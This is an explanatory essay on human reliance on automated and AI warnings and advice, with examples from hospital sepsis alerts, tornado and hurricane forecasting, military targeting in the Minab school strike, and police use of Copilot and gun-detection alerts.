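A system can be good at detecting a rare danger and still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a hospital uses AI to monitor 10,000 patients, of whom 100 are developing a dangerous illness. The system flags 90% of those 100 and only 5% of the other 9,900, which makes 90 true alarms and 495 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are true.

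In general, if a share *p* of patients is ill, and the system flags a share *s* of the ill and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of alarms that are true = *sp* / [*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)].

| Ill patients in 10,000 | Share of the ill flagged | Share of the rest flagged | Alarms | True alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 5% | 585 | 15% |
| 100 | 100% | 5% | 595 | 17% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 189 | 48% |
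| 1,000 | 90% | 5% | 1,350 | 67% |

Catching every ill patient would hardly change the share of alarms that are true, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of patients who are well. The last row shows the same system on wards where illness is ten times as common. Nurses there could have good reason to think well of it, while nurses elsewhere are right to expect most of its alarms to be false.

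A nurse who answers ten alarms from the original system has about a 19% chance of finding nobody ill. Staff with many such experiences may start to respond slowly or not at all, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Whether that is reasonable depends on the time and risk a response involves. If about 15% of alarms are correct, staff must check 6.5 patients to find one who is ill. At five minutes per check, that is about half an hour per case, which is little time to spend when the illness can kill. The same 15% might not justify giving every flagged patient a risky drug, because a riskier action requires a higher chance that the patient is ill.

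### Nurses and bedside monitors

Some of the most direct evidence on alarm fatigue comes from bedside monitors, which need no AI to sound an alarm when a reading such as heart rate crosses a set limit. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Of the alarms about a patient's condition, 87% in intensive care and 99% on a general ward needed no action. The more needless alarms a patient's monitor had produced in the past two hours, the longer nurses took to respond to the next one. The study was too small to rule out other explanations, such as a heavier workload.

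Slower responses do little harm if nurses can tell which alarms matter. HealthDay reported on a later study by Bonafide's team, covering 100 children and more than 11,000 alarms, only 0.5% of which needed action. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to alarms in general but under one minute when action was needed. No child was harmed by a delay. The nurses could apparently tell which alarms to ignore. But only about 55 alarms needed action, so even if nurses were dangerously late for one in fifty such alarms, there would be about a one in three chance that a study of this size included no such case.

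### Hospital staff and sepsis alerts

Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. To predict it, hundreds of these hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the records company Epic Systems. The first version, from 2018, was a fairly simple statistical model, though some researchers call it AI. The second, from 2022, uses machine learning.

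Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the second version of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who didn't 82% to 92% of the time. Yet with the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, so ignoring them could waste that time.

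Those percentages count each patient once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. Depending on the health system, staff would have had to evaluate between 24 and 69 high scores to find one that was followed by sepsis within four hours. At five minutes each, that would take between two and nearly six hours per case. A busy nurse could reasonably ignore most of these repeats. A hospital can silence them for several hours after the first alert, but then staff get no new alert if the patient gets worse during that time.

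Staff had better reasons to ignore the first version of the Epic sepsis model. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reported that it flagged nearly one patient in five and was right about 12% of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* recounts that the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, after nurses complained that there were too many. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that, in two county emergency departments, the model caught too few cases to be useful and was about as good as random alerts at not flagging healthy patients.

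*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. AgileMD's *Sepsis Alliance Webinar Recap* gives the same figure for Yale's hospitals, where the model produced over 140,000 alerts in ten months, or about 460 a day. AgileMD promotes a competing tool, and staff may have checked some patients without acknowledging the alert. Low response rates are common for hospital alerts of every kind. *Alert to Action* (2023) reports that staff at Ochsner Health in Louisiana acted on 16.5% of alerts from new AI sepsis tools, compared with 8% to 12% of alerts in general.

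Staff paid far more attention to TREWS, a machine-learning system from Johns Hopkins University. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that staff evaluated 89% of its 31,591 alerts, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated, so checking an alert was more often worthwhile. At clinicians' suggestion, the developers had made one hospital's version wait for a sign of organ trouble before alerting anyone. Mirugwe thinks involving clinicians from the start explains much of the system's success, but acknowledges that TREWS and the Epic model differ in many other ways.

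Patients seem to benefit when staff respond promptly. The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. The study linked confirmed alerts to better outcomes, which Mirugwe reports included fewer deaths and earlier antibiotics. But doctors did not confirm alerts at random. They may recognise sepsis sooner in patients with typical symptoms, who may also be easier to save.

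The review also covers two randomised trials. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60% to 68%, although the median wait fell by only four minutes. In an emergency department, a warning in the patient's record combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients treated with this combination also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for the other patients. The pharmacist may have made the warning harder to overlook, but the trial tested both measures together, so it can't separate their effects.

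### Tornado warnings and the fear of crying wolf

About three in four US tornado warnings are also false alarms. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) studied warnings from human forecasters, not AI, and found that tornadoes killed more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that prove false, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%.

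Deaths are indirect evidence that people ignored warnings. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning or other severe weather and asked what they had done. The odds that people had taken any protective action were about 18% lower where the county's false-alarm ratio was ten percentage points higher. They urge caution about this result and note that most earlier research, including work on hurricanes and floods, found no such effect.

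In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and also found no such effect. The false-alarm ratio in participants' counties averaged nearly 88%, but it did not predict whether they had acted on a warning. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to follow future warnings, while 38% said they would second-guess them. Participants also reported feeling far more relief and gratitude after a false alarm than during a warning, and no more anger. They might be less forgiving of an AI system, as people often are.

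The two surveys seem to conflict, because the estimates from Lim and colleagues are precise enough to make an effect as large as Trainor's unlikely. They differ possibly because Trainor's participants described a recent event, while Lim's recalled older ones. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways that neither survey measured.

In both surveys, people's impressions of how often warnings were false bore little relation to the actual rate. Lim's participants guessed 39% on average. This makes it less likely that people count false alarms and stop responding after too many. False alarms may somewhat reduce the number of people who take shelter, but the evidence doesn't suggest that most people start ignoring warnings. If forecasters issued fewer warnings, they would miss more tornadoes, and research by Ripberger and colleagues, summarised by Lim and colleagues,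 found that missed tornadoes also reduce trust.

### How hurricane forecasters came to rely on AI

The US National Hurricane Center began using AI models in late June 2025. In 2026 it added Google DeepMind's model to some of the combined forecasts that its specialists consult. Dan Brown, the centre's operations chief, ranks DeepMind's model among the best aids for predicting a storm's path and strength (AFP, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, eNCA, 2026). He also includes HCCA, the centre's own method of combining models and correcting their biases.

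This was unusually fast, since new models normally take years to refine after they are introduced, according to Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. It helped that the centre's forecasters had worked with Google DeepMind (2026) on the model, whose three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The forecasters could also score the model themselves instead of relying on the company's claims.

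Forecasters score each model by measuring the distance between the position it predicted for a storm some days ahead and the storm's actual position. Models run every 6 or 12 hours, so each one makes 14 to 28 forecasts of a storm that lasts a week.

The hurricane specialist Michael Lowry published the scores up to 6 September in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). DeepMind's model predicted paths better than any other publicly available model, and its five-day forecasts beat the centre's official ones by as much as 30%. On storm strength it only matched the official forecast, and HCCA did better than both. Forecasters can also use the scores to see when to trust a model for one purpose and not another. In 2025, a European AI model was about as good as DeepMind's at predicting paths, but its forecasts of strength were worse than assuming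 the historical average.

In October 2026, conventional models at first predicted that Hurricane Isaias would hit south-eastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle. The storm came ashore in the Panhandle, near Destin. By then, forecasters had more than a year of accuracy scores for DeepMind's model, so they didn't have to rely on a single success that could have been luck.

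The centre's specialists are still responsible for the official forecast. Brown said individual models can "wildly flip" from one run to the next, and that specialists also use live aircraft and satellite data to judge a storm's structure. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest average error but jumped around, while the official forecast moved steadily east. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the centre, thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner. Consistency matters because officials can't easily order an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then order it again.

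Even so, a gap of up to 30% suggests that the specialists may still rely too little on DeepMind's model. Suppose its typical error is 70 miles and another model's is 100. If their errors were independent, averaging the two forecasts would cut the typical error to about 61 miles, so the specialists have good reason not to just copy the best model. But an official forecast with a typical error of 100 miles would be much worse than this average. The centre knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, and real models share some of their errors, but these reasons may not explain the whole gap.

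### Why some users learn when to listen

Hurricane forecasters soon find out whether a model was right, and their forecasts do not change where the storm goes. Hospital staff get many alerts, but the feedback is less clear. If a doctor gives early antibiotics after a sepsis alert and the patient recovers, it may be impossible to know whether the treatment worked or the alert was false. If the doctor dismisses the alert, the patient may deteriorate hours later, during someone else's shift.

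Forecasters can also compare several models with each other and with measurements from the storm. The nurses in Philadelphia had less information, but they could tell a dangerous heart rhythm from a loose sensor and check on the child. An alert that gives only a risk score is harder to judge, especially if the patient still looks well.

Members of the public have the least evidence about how reliable warnings are. The average participant in the surveys by Lim and colleagues lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, whereas a typical filmed session in the Philadelphia study had 75 alarms in about five hours. Trainor and colleagues point out that the weather service had no official way of telling people that a warning had been false, or why. Residents had to judge by what they could see, as the man by the river did when he looked at the water.

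## How has reliance on AI gone wrong in military targeting?

People who choose military targets can struggle to judge how far to rely on an AI system because they may never learn who was in a building they attacked. Hurricane forecasters, by contrast, find out within days whether a model was right.

### Simulated drone strikes

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) recreated this lack of feedback in two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants played the operator of an armed drone that visited 12 sites. At each site, they saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for about two-thirds of a second each. Four carried a symbol for enemy fighters and four a symbol for civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were. A robot then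 gave its opinion, which participants didn't know was random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, without ever finding out whether they had been right.

The robot told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs. Even so, they usually changed their answer when it disagreed.

| | Laboratory (135 students) | Online (423 US adults) |
|---|---|---|
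| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers changed when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Answers changed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed when it disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The robot disagreed in only half of the 12 trials, and people hardly ever changed an answer it supported. Their accuracy over all the trials would therefore have fallen about half as far, to roughly 63% in the laboratory and 53% online.

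If the students' first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot went on to disagree, they gave up about 53% of their right answers and 72% of their wrong ones. In signal detection terms, their sensitivity (*d*′) was about 0.5 and their criterion (*c*) about −0.3. People in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed were about as poor at telling good advice from bad, but they leaned against advice, while these students leaned towards it. (The online averages imply that people gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones, although the paper's statistical model found the opposite.)

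Participants seem to have believed the robot rather than merely obeyed it. Those who thought it more intelligent gave in more often, and the online group rated its ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85. Students also gave in more often when they were unsure. Those who kept their answer against the robot's advice had been 66% sure of it on average, compared with 49% for those who changed. The robot's appearance mattered little. Students gave in as readily to a projected image as to a life-sized humanoid in the room, and when a plain machine displayed conflicting advice in a text box, participants still changed their answers 65% of the time.

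In principle, participants could have used how often the robot agreed with them to work out that it was guessing. If a participant is right 70% of the time, the robot is right with probability *r*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree, by both being right or both being wrong, in a share 0.7*r* + 0.3(1 − *r*) of trials. That share is one half only if *r* is one half. But 12 trials are too few for participants to notice this. A robot that was right 90% of the time would agree with them in 66% of trials on average, but in six or fewer of 12 about one time in five. Participants also had no way of knowing their own accuracy. The experiment therefore gave them very little evidence that they were wrong about the robot.

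Holbrook and colleagues emphasize that the task does not resemble real target identification. It tested memory for a symbol, and the participants were neither soldiers nor under great stress. The instructions also said that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, which makes firing on weak evidence easier to defend than it would be for the officer with a 99% threshold. Participants were still less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so they kept some of their caution about killing despite the robot's advice.

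### Does knowing about AI help?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave an aircraft-recognition task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or wholly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then got advice, right or wrong at random, from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The instructions described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing.

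Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to overestimate it, and people who knew a lot to recognise its limits. They combined participants' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. When the advice came from an AI, people at the bottom of the index changed their answer about 20% of the time. The rate peaked at 25% around the middle and fell to 16% at the top.

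These rates include rounds in which the advice matched the first answer, leaving nothing to change, so they are not comparable with the 58% and 67% in the drone experiments. They also don't distinguish changes for the better from changes for the worse. The 16% could therefore reflect good judgement or simple aversion, and it is lower than the 20% that Horowitz and Kahn interpret as slight aversion among the least informed.

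A result in the appendix is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, accuracy in using an algorithm's advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their scores on an index of AI background increased. But few people scored near the top of the index. The highest score was 0.86, three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of some 9,000 got full marks on both knowledge questions.

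Participants changed their answers more often when the adviser had been through extensive testing. They followed the human analyst most when the advisers were well tested, but preferred the AI when the advisers were still in testing. So people may trust an unfinished AI system more than they would trust a trainee.

Those participants were civilians. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* describes a 2026 comparison of 236 cadets at the US Army's officer academy with 702 demographically similar members of the public. The cadets scored nearly twice as high on knowledge of AI and were less than half as likely to accept a wrong answer from it. About twice as many cadets as civilians worried about dangerous consequences, but more cadets also saw strong beneficial uses for AI (88%, compared with 73% of the public).

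The academy had made humans and machines a special theme of its 2024–25 academic year, so training may explain part of the difference. But the academy also selects its cadets, so comparing them with outsiders cannot separate the effects of training from differences that existed before they enrolled. Horowitz told Defense One that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The researchers also wanted to know whether the pressures of battle make soldiers more inclined to trust faulty output, but cadets at an academy are not under those pressures. The cadets were more likely than civilians to check the AI's own confidence indicators, which helps only when those indicators track accuracy. In chatbots, they often don't.

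Armed forces relied too much on automation long before these studies. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one British and one American, and killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid. The organisation usually defaulted to the automated settings, which made the error more dangerous. An operator who doubted the system would have had to go against this practice as well as the information on the screen.

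### How a school in Minab became a target

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that between 170 and 264 pupils were there, most of them girls aged 7 to 12.

Death counts differ. Airwars (2026), which investigates civilian casualties, gives at least 157 dead and 95 wounded, while Just Security gives at least 165 dead. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives the lowest recent figure, 156, including 120 children.

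The Pentagon had not released its review by late November, so the public account depends on anonymous officials and journalists' own reporting. Investigators submitted findings in April to Central Command, the headquarters that ran the attack. Egypt Independent quotes an official who blamed the later delay on failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Much of the detail comes from a September Bloomberg report, which Калинин (2026) relays in Russian in *Провал разведки и технологий*. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026) gives the main findings in Chinese.

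American intelligence had classified the site as military years before the war. It had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, but by 2018 commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. Anyone who checked the main database could still have taken the site for a military target.

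According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*, investigators did not at first fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command. Albergotti (2026) describes the usual procedure in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Central Command keeps a list of targets that the United States has compiled over decades, and military lawyers examine it. Reviewers recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel for changes.

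Only a comparison of old and new images would show that walls and a separate entrance had been added. It is unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison before the Minab strike. A reviewer who saw a recent image and an old label would have had little reason to ask for one.

Staff planned strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. According to Albergotti, it combines satellite images, radar and human intelligence, uses language models to summarise documents, and can suggest targets and the weapons to use against them. It reduces hours or days of planning to minutes. More than 100,000 personnel now use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

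With its help, American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. We can't infer from this rate how long anyone spent on the school, because fifty reviewers working in parallel around the clock could have given each target more than an hour, and planners would have chosen many of the targets long before. But Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to make sure a target is legitimate. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics raised the same concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

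Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that staff ignored them for the sake of "expediency". According to The New Arab, the sources believed this decision contributed directly to the strike.

### Was it over-reliance on AI?

Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators had named over-reliance on AI as one cause of the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

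If both statements are accurate, those staff over-trusted Maven by crediting it with a check that its maker did not consider part of its role. Their trust in it to combine data or plan a strike could have been entirely deserved. Lee and See's idea that trust should vary with the function in use applies here, but it assumes that users know which functions a system has. When a platform gathers so much information in one place, users can easily get the impression that something has already checked whether the information is consistent.

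Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed people instead. They said intelligence analysts failed to recognise subtle changes in the images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to put it in the database. American officials also told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

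These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The March sources explained that the false information came from people, and the September report adds a reason why nobody caught it. An analyst's failure could have put the school on the list, and misplaced faith in software could have kept it there. The September report has the advantage of drawing on an investigation that had interviewed people involved in the strike, although it too relies on unnamed officials.

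Sources disagree more sharply about whether AI proposed the school as a target. Albergotti wrote that the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets, and that the school had probably been on the list already. But the Arms Control Association cites a preliminary Central Command assessment that the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. If it did, staff acted on wrong AI output that a check would have exposed, which is over-reliance in the full sense. If Maven only displayed an existing target, the wrong output came from a database, and staff wrongly assumed that the software had vetted it.

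CNN's account is also hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's. In one, staff waited for a warning that never came, while in the other they dismissed the warnings they received. The accounts may describe different software or different people. If both are true, the headquarters relied on its systems too much in one respect and too little in another. Telling staff to trust the machine less would have addressed only the first error and might have made the second worse.

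The military arguably used too little AI. Albergotti argues that software would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search or a closer comparison of images could have revealed the school. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want automatic cross-checks against public services such as Google Maps, with a person reviewing any anomalies. A text search looks like an easy way to find a school that appeared in Iranian business listings, but image analysis is less certain to have worked. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites 2024 figures showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Newer versions may do better, but nobody has published a test of whether they can recognise that a barracks has become a school.

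### Does AI make mistaken strikes more common?

Armed forces made similar mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians the military had misidentified. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. In his view, AI that simply copies existing military tasks can produce the same errors faster.

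Faster targeting can increase the number of mistaken strikes even if AI makes each strike safer. Suppose planners mistakenly hit civilians in two out of every 100 strikes without AI and in one out of every 100 with it. If AI lets them carry out 300 strikes in the time that 100 used to take, they will hit civilians three times instead of twice. The military could truthfully report that its error rate had halved, even though it had made more mistakes. Whether the extra strikes were worth it would depend on what they achieved, and Feldstein thinks leaders in the Iran war confused the number of targets hit with progress towards victory.

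Measuring AI's effect on the error rate would require a record of which strikes used it. American forces struck sites in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that machine-learning software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI, had helped to identify targets. Airwars reports that the strikes allegedly killed up to three civilians and that the Pentagon later acknowledged one civilian casualty. But the military has said that it cannot tell which of the strikes used machine learning, so no one can say whether the software contributed to the harm, prevented more of it or played no part.

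Even a complete record would not show by itself whether AI made strikes more dangerous to civilians. Commanders might use AI mainly for hidden or moving targets, which are harder to identify, and AI-assisted strikes would then look more dangerous even if the software helped. Or they might use it in fast campaigns with many old, fixed targets, where the main danger is an outdated file. A fair comparison would need similar targets prepared with and without AI, and an independent count of the civilians killed in each group. If a campaign kills more civilians after a military adopts AI, the increase is also hard to attribute to the software, because the number of strikes, the kind of target and the rules of engagement may have changed too.

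The Minab strike is better evidence about causes than any such total, because officials have described particular decisions. But it is only one strike, and the descriptions are second-hand. Even if investigators are right that over-reliance contributed, a slower headquarters with no AI might have picked the same site from the same list.

### What can a human approver add?

Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision to strike, according to EconoTimes. He may well be right, but a human decision would have protected the school only if the person making it had a way to find out that the file was wrong.

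Suppose that a target list has 1,000 entries and that 20 of the sites have become civilian since analysts classified them. Every file still describes a military site. An approver who reads only the files will approve all 1,000, because nothing in them distinguishes the 20 from the rest. In general,

odds that a target is military after approval = odds before × (share of military sites approved / share of civilian sites approved).

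Here the approver passes every site of both kinds, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 980 to 20, a probability of 98%. A second and third approver with the same files would not change that probability, however careful they were. The officer from the earlier example, who should attack only when at least 99% sure, would have no more justification for attacking after the three approvals than before them.

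Now suppose someone compares each file with fresh images and public listings. This check catches 80% of the sites that have become civilian, but also wrongly flags 5% of the real military targets. The officer attacks only the sites that pass. In the last row of the table, a real target counts as a gain of 1 and a mistaken attack on civilians as a loss of 99.

| | Approval from the file alone | Approval after a fresh check |
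|---|---|---|
| Sites attacked | 1,000 | 935 |
| Real military targets among them | 980 | 931 |
| Civilian sites among them | 20 | 4 |
| Chance that an attacked site is military | 98% | 99.6% |
| Gain minus harm | −1,000 | +535 |

The fresh check makes a harmful campaign defensible, but it leaves 49 real targets alone until someone can check them again. Reading the old files more carefully could not have achieved this, because the improvement comes from new evidence. A junior analyst who can search the web may have more of that evidence than a general who sees only a summary.

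The example also suggests how to treat warnings like those CNN described. Suppose that 600 of the 1,000 files carry a warning because they are overdue for checking, and that these include all 20 civilian sites. Only one warning in 30 would then concern a civilian site, and staff who had checked a dozen without finding one might reasonably expect the next check to be a waste of time. But a one-in-30 chance that a site is civilian is more than three times the 1% that the officer can accept. Unlike the nurse with a monitor full of false alarms, the officer can usually postpone the strike until someone has checked, so the low rate of true warnings doesn't justify ignoring them.

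Even when the files are correct, human approvers can still consider whether an attack is lawful, whether the target is worth the harm to people nearby, and whether to wait until a building is empty. They may also know something the file omits. But the more sites they must approve, the less time they have to use what they know. Albergotti reports a worry that reviewers will feel pressure to approve decisions without enough time to consider the danger to civilians. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, also warned Albergotti of "short-circuiting critical human review".

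Approval can make matters worse if it gives others a reason to stop checking. An analyst may pass a doubtful file because a lawyer will examine it, the lawyer may assume that the analyst has verified the facts, and both may assume that the software would have flagged a problem. Each approval then adds confidence but no evidence. Doctors face a similar problem when an AI's second opinion repeats their mistake, but they can examine the patient again.

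Automating the check would not solve the problem by itself. A second AI system that read only the same database, or another program's summaries of it, would also have identified the school as a military site. To catch the error at Minab, a system would have needed information from outside the database, such as the 2019 note, the satellite archive or the listings that showed a school.

Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that no one checks an AI tool's answer afterwards, because a military that doesn't assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its tools are helping. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours of the Minab strike that the United States was responsible. That knowledge could have prompted planners to recheck other old files before the next day's attacks, even if they didn't yet know what part Maven had played.

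## How has reliance on AI gone wrong in police and security work?

Police can make good use of output that is probably wrong, because starting an inquiry requires much less certainty than acting on its result. If a computer search produces a name that has a 1 in 12 chance of being right, that justifies spending an hour finding out where the person was at the time of the crime, but not an arrest. In Birmingham, Baltimore County and New York in 2025, people acted on AI output that justified only a further check. As at Minab, each organisation already held information that could have exposed the mistake.

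### The case for barring Maccabi Tel Aviv's supporters

On 16 October 2025, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group advised the football club Aston Villa to give no tickets to visiting supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv for a match on 6 November. The group was following a recommendation from West Midlands Police, who had at first planned for the visitors to attend. The police changed their minds because of what they believed about the disorder when Maccabi played in Amsterdam in November 2024.

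The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of parliament, found that some of the force's key claims about Amsterdam came from an unauthorised query to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The officer in charge of the operation had already included some of this material in a letter on 10 October, after the group's chair asked for a clearer rationale. A longer police report for a meeting on 24 October added that Maccabi had last played in Britain against West Ham in November 2023, a match that never took place.

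Cooke (2026), in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, lists that claim and seven other inaccuracies in the longer report. One was that Maccabi supporters had thrown members of the public into a river. Dutch police told Cooke, then the chief inspector of constabulary, that the only person thrown into the water was a Maccabi supporter. Not every error came from Copilot. The report gave the number of officers on the streets of Amsterdam as 5,000, which Craig Guildford, the chief constable, later called a "professional assumption". Dutch police had mentioned that figure when talking about a match in Paris.

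The invented match can't have caused the original decision, because the group had made it eight days earlier. The letter of 10 October may have contributed to it. Cooke found that the police did not repeat the letter's errors when they briefed the group on 16 October, but that the commanders would have had those errors in mind when they recommended the ban. The longer report mattered later, because the chair said the group would rely on it to consider the issue afresh.

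The force had a unit for validating intelligence, but it did not check everything in the report, and the commander responsible for intelligence was not involved in preparing it. The advisory group was a second check, but according to the Home Affairs Committee, it accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more justification afterwards. Police then collected evidence for a decision they had already recommended and publicly defended.

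Cooke attributes the errors partly to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Officers could have looked up the West Ham match in a list of fixtures, but they had little reason to check because they already thought the visitors were dangerous. They had better evidence of a different danger, as they had intelligence that some people in Birmingham meant to "arm themselves" before the match. The force told the public much less about that threat than about the visitors' behaviour.

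Guildford twice told the committee that the false match had not come from AI, first blaming "social media scraping" and then a Google search. He corrected this in January 2026, and the committee accepted that he had not meant to mislead it. The force said it was "extremely sorry" and that its errors were unintentional, Sky Sports reported. His temporary successor suspended the use of Copilot and ordered training, according to The Jewish Chronicle. People made some of the errors without Copilot, so suspending it would not have prevented those. The inspectorate's final report recommends that chief constables check the quality of any AI-assisted intelligence and that members of advisory groups declare when they have used AI, according to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026).

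The police conduct watchdog is investigating Guildford, along with three officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took false information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings, according to the IOPC (2026).

### An alert that reviewers had already cancelled

In Baltimore County, Maryland, a human check of an AI alert worked, but the person who called for the police did not know the result. The county's schools use Omnilert, a system that looks for guns in images from thousands of security cameras. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating a bag of Doritos outside Kenwood High School.

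Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7.04 p.m., and three trained reviewers, one of them from the police, had cancelled it by 7.06. At 7.17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first patrol officer arrived at 7.23, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon", although the alert had flagged only a possible gun in a picture. Police drew their guns on Allen and found no weapon.

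The principal had opened the alert on a phone and enlarged the picture. According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that doing this could make a user overlook the text message cancelling the alert. The principal tried to reach safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after talking to police who had already cleared the grounds. Under the county's rules, principals receive alerts only for information, but 15 people received this one and each could have acted on it separately.

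Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts in the county had required a call to the police. A school shooting is so terrible that even a chance below 1 in 100 may justify an urgent response. But the principal called 11 minutes after the reviewers had cleared the alert, so waiting to reach one of them would have done no harm.

Omnilert replied that the system had worked as intended, because it detected a possible threat and sent it for human review (Latin Opinion Baltimore carried the statement in Spanish). That is a fair defence of the software, but Allen's safety depended on the whole procedure. A company spokesperson attributed the alert to the lighting on the bag, while the inspector general attributed it to the position and angle of Allen's hand.

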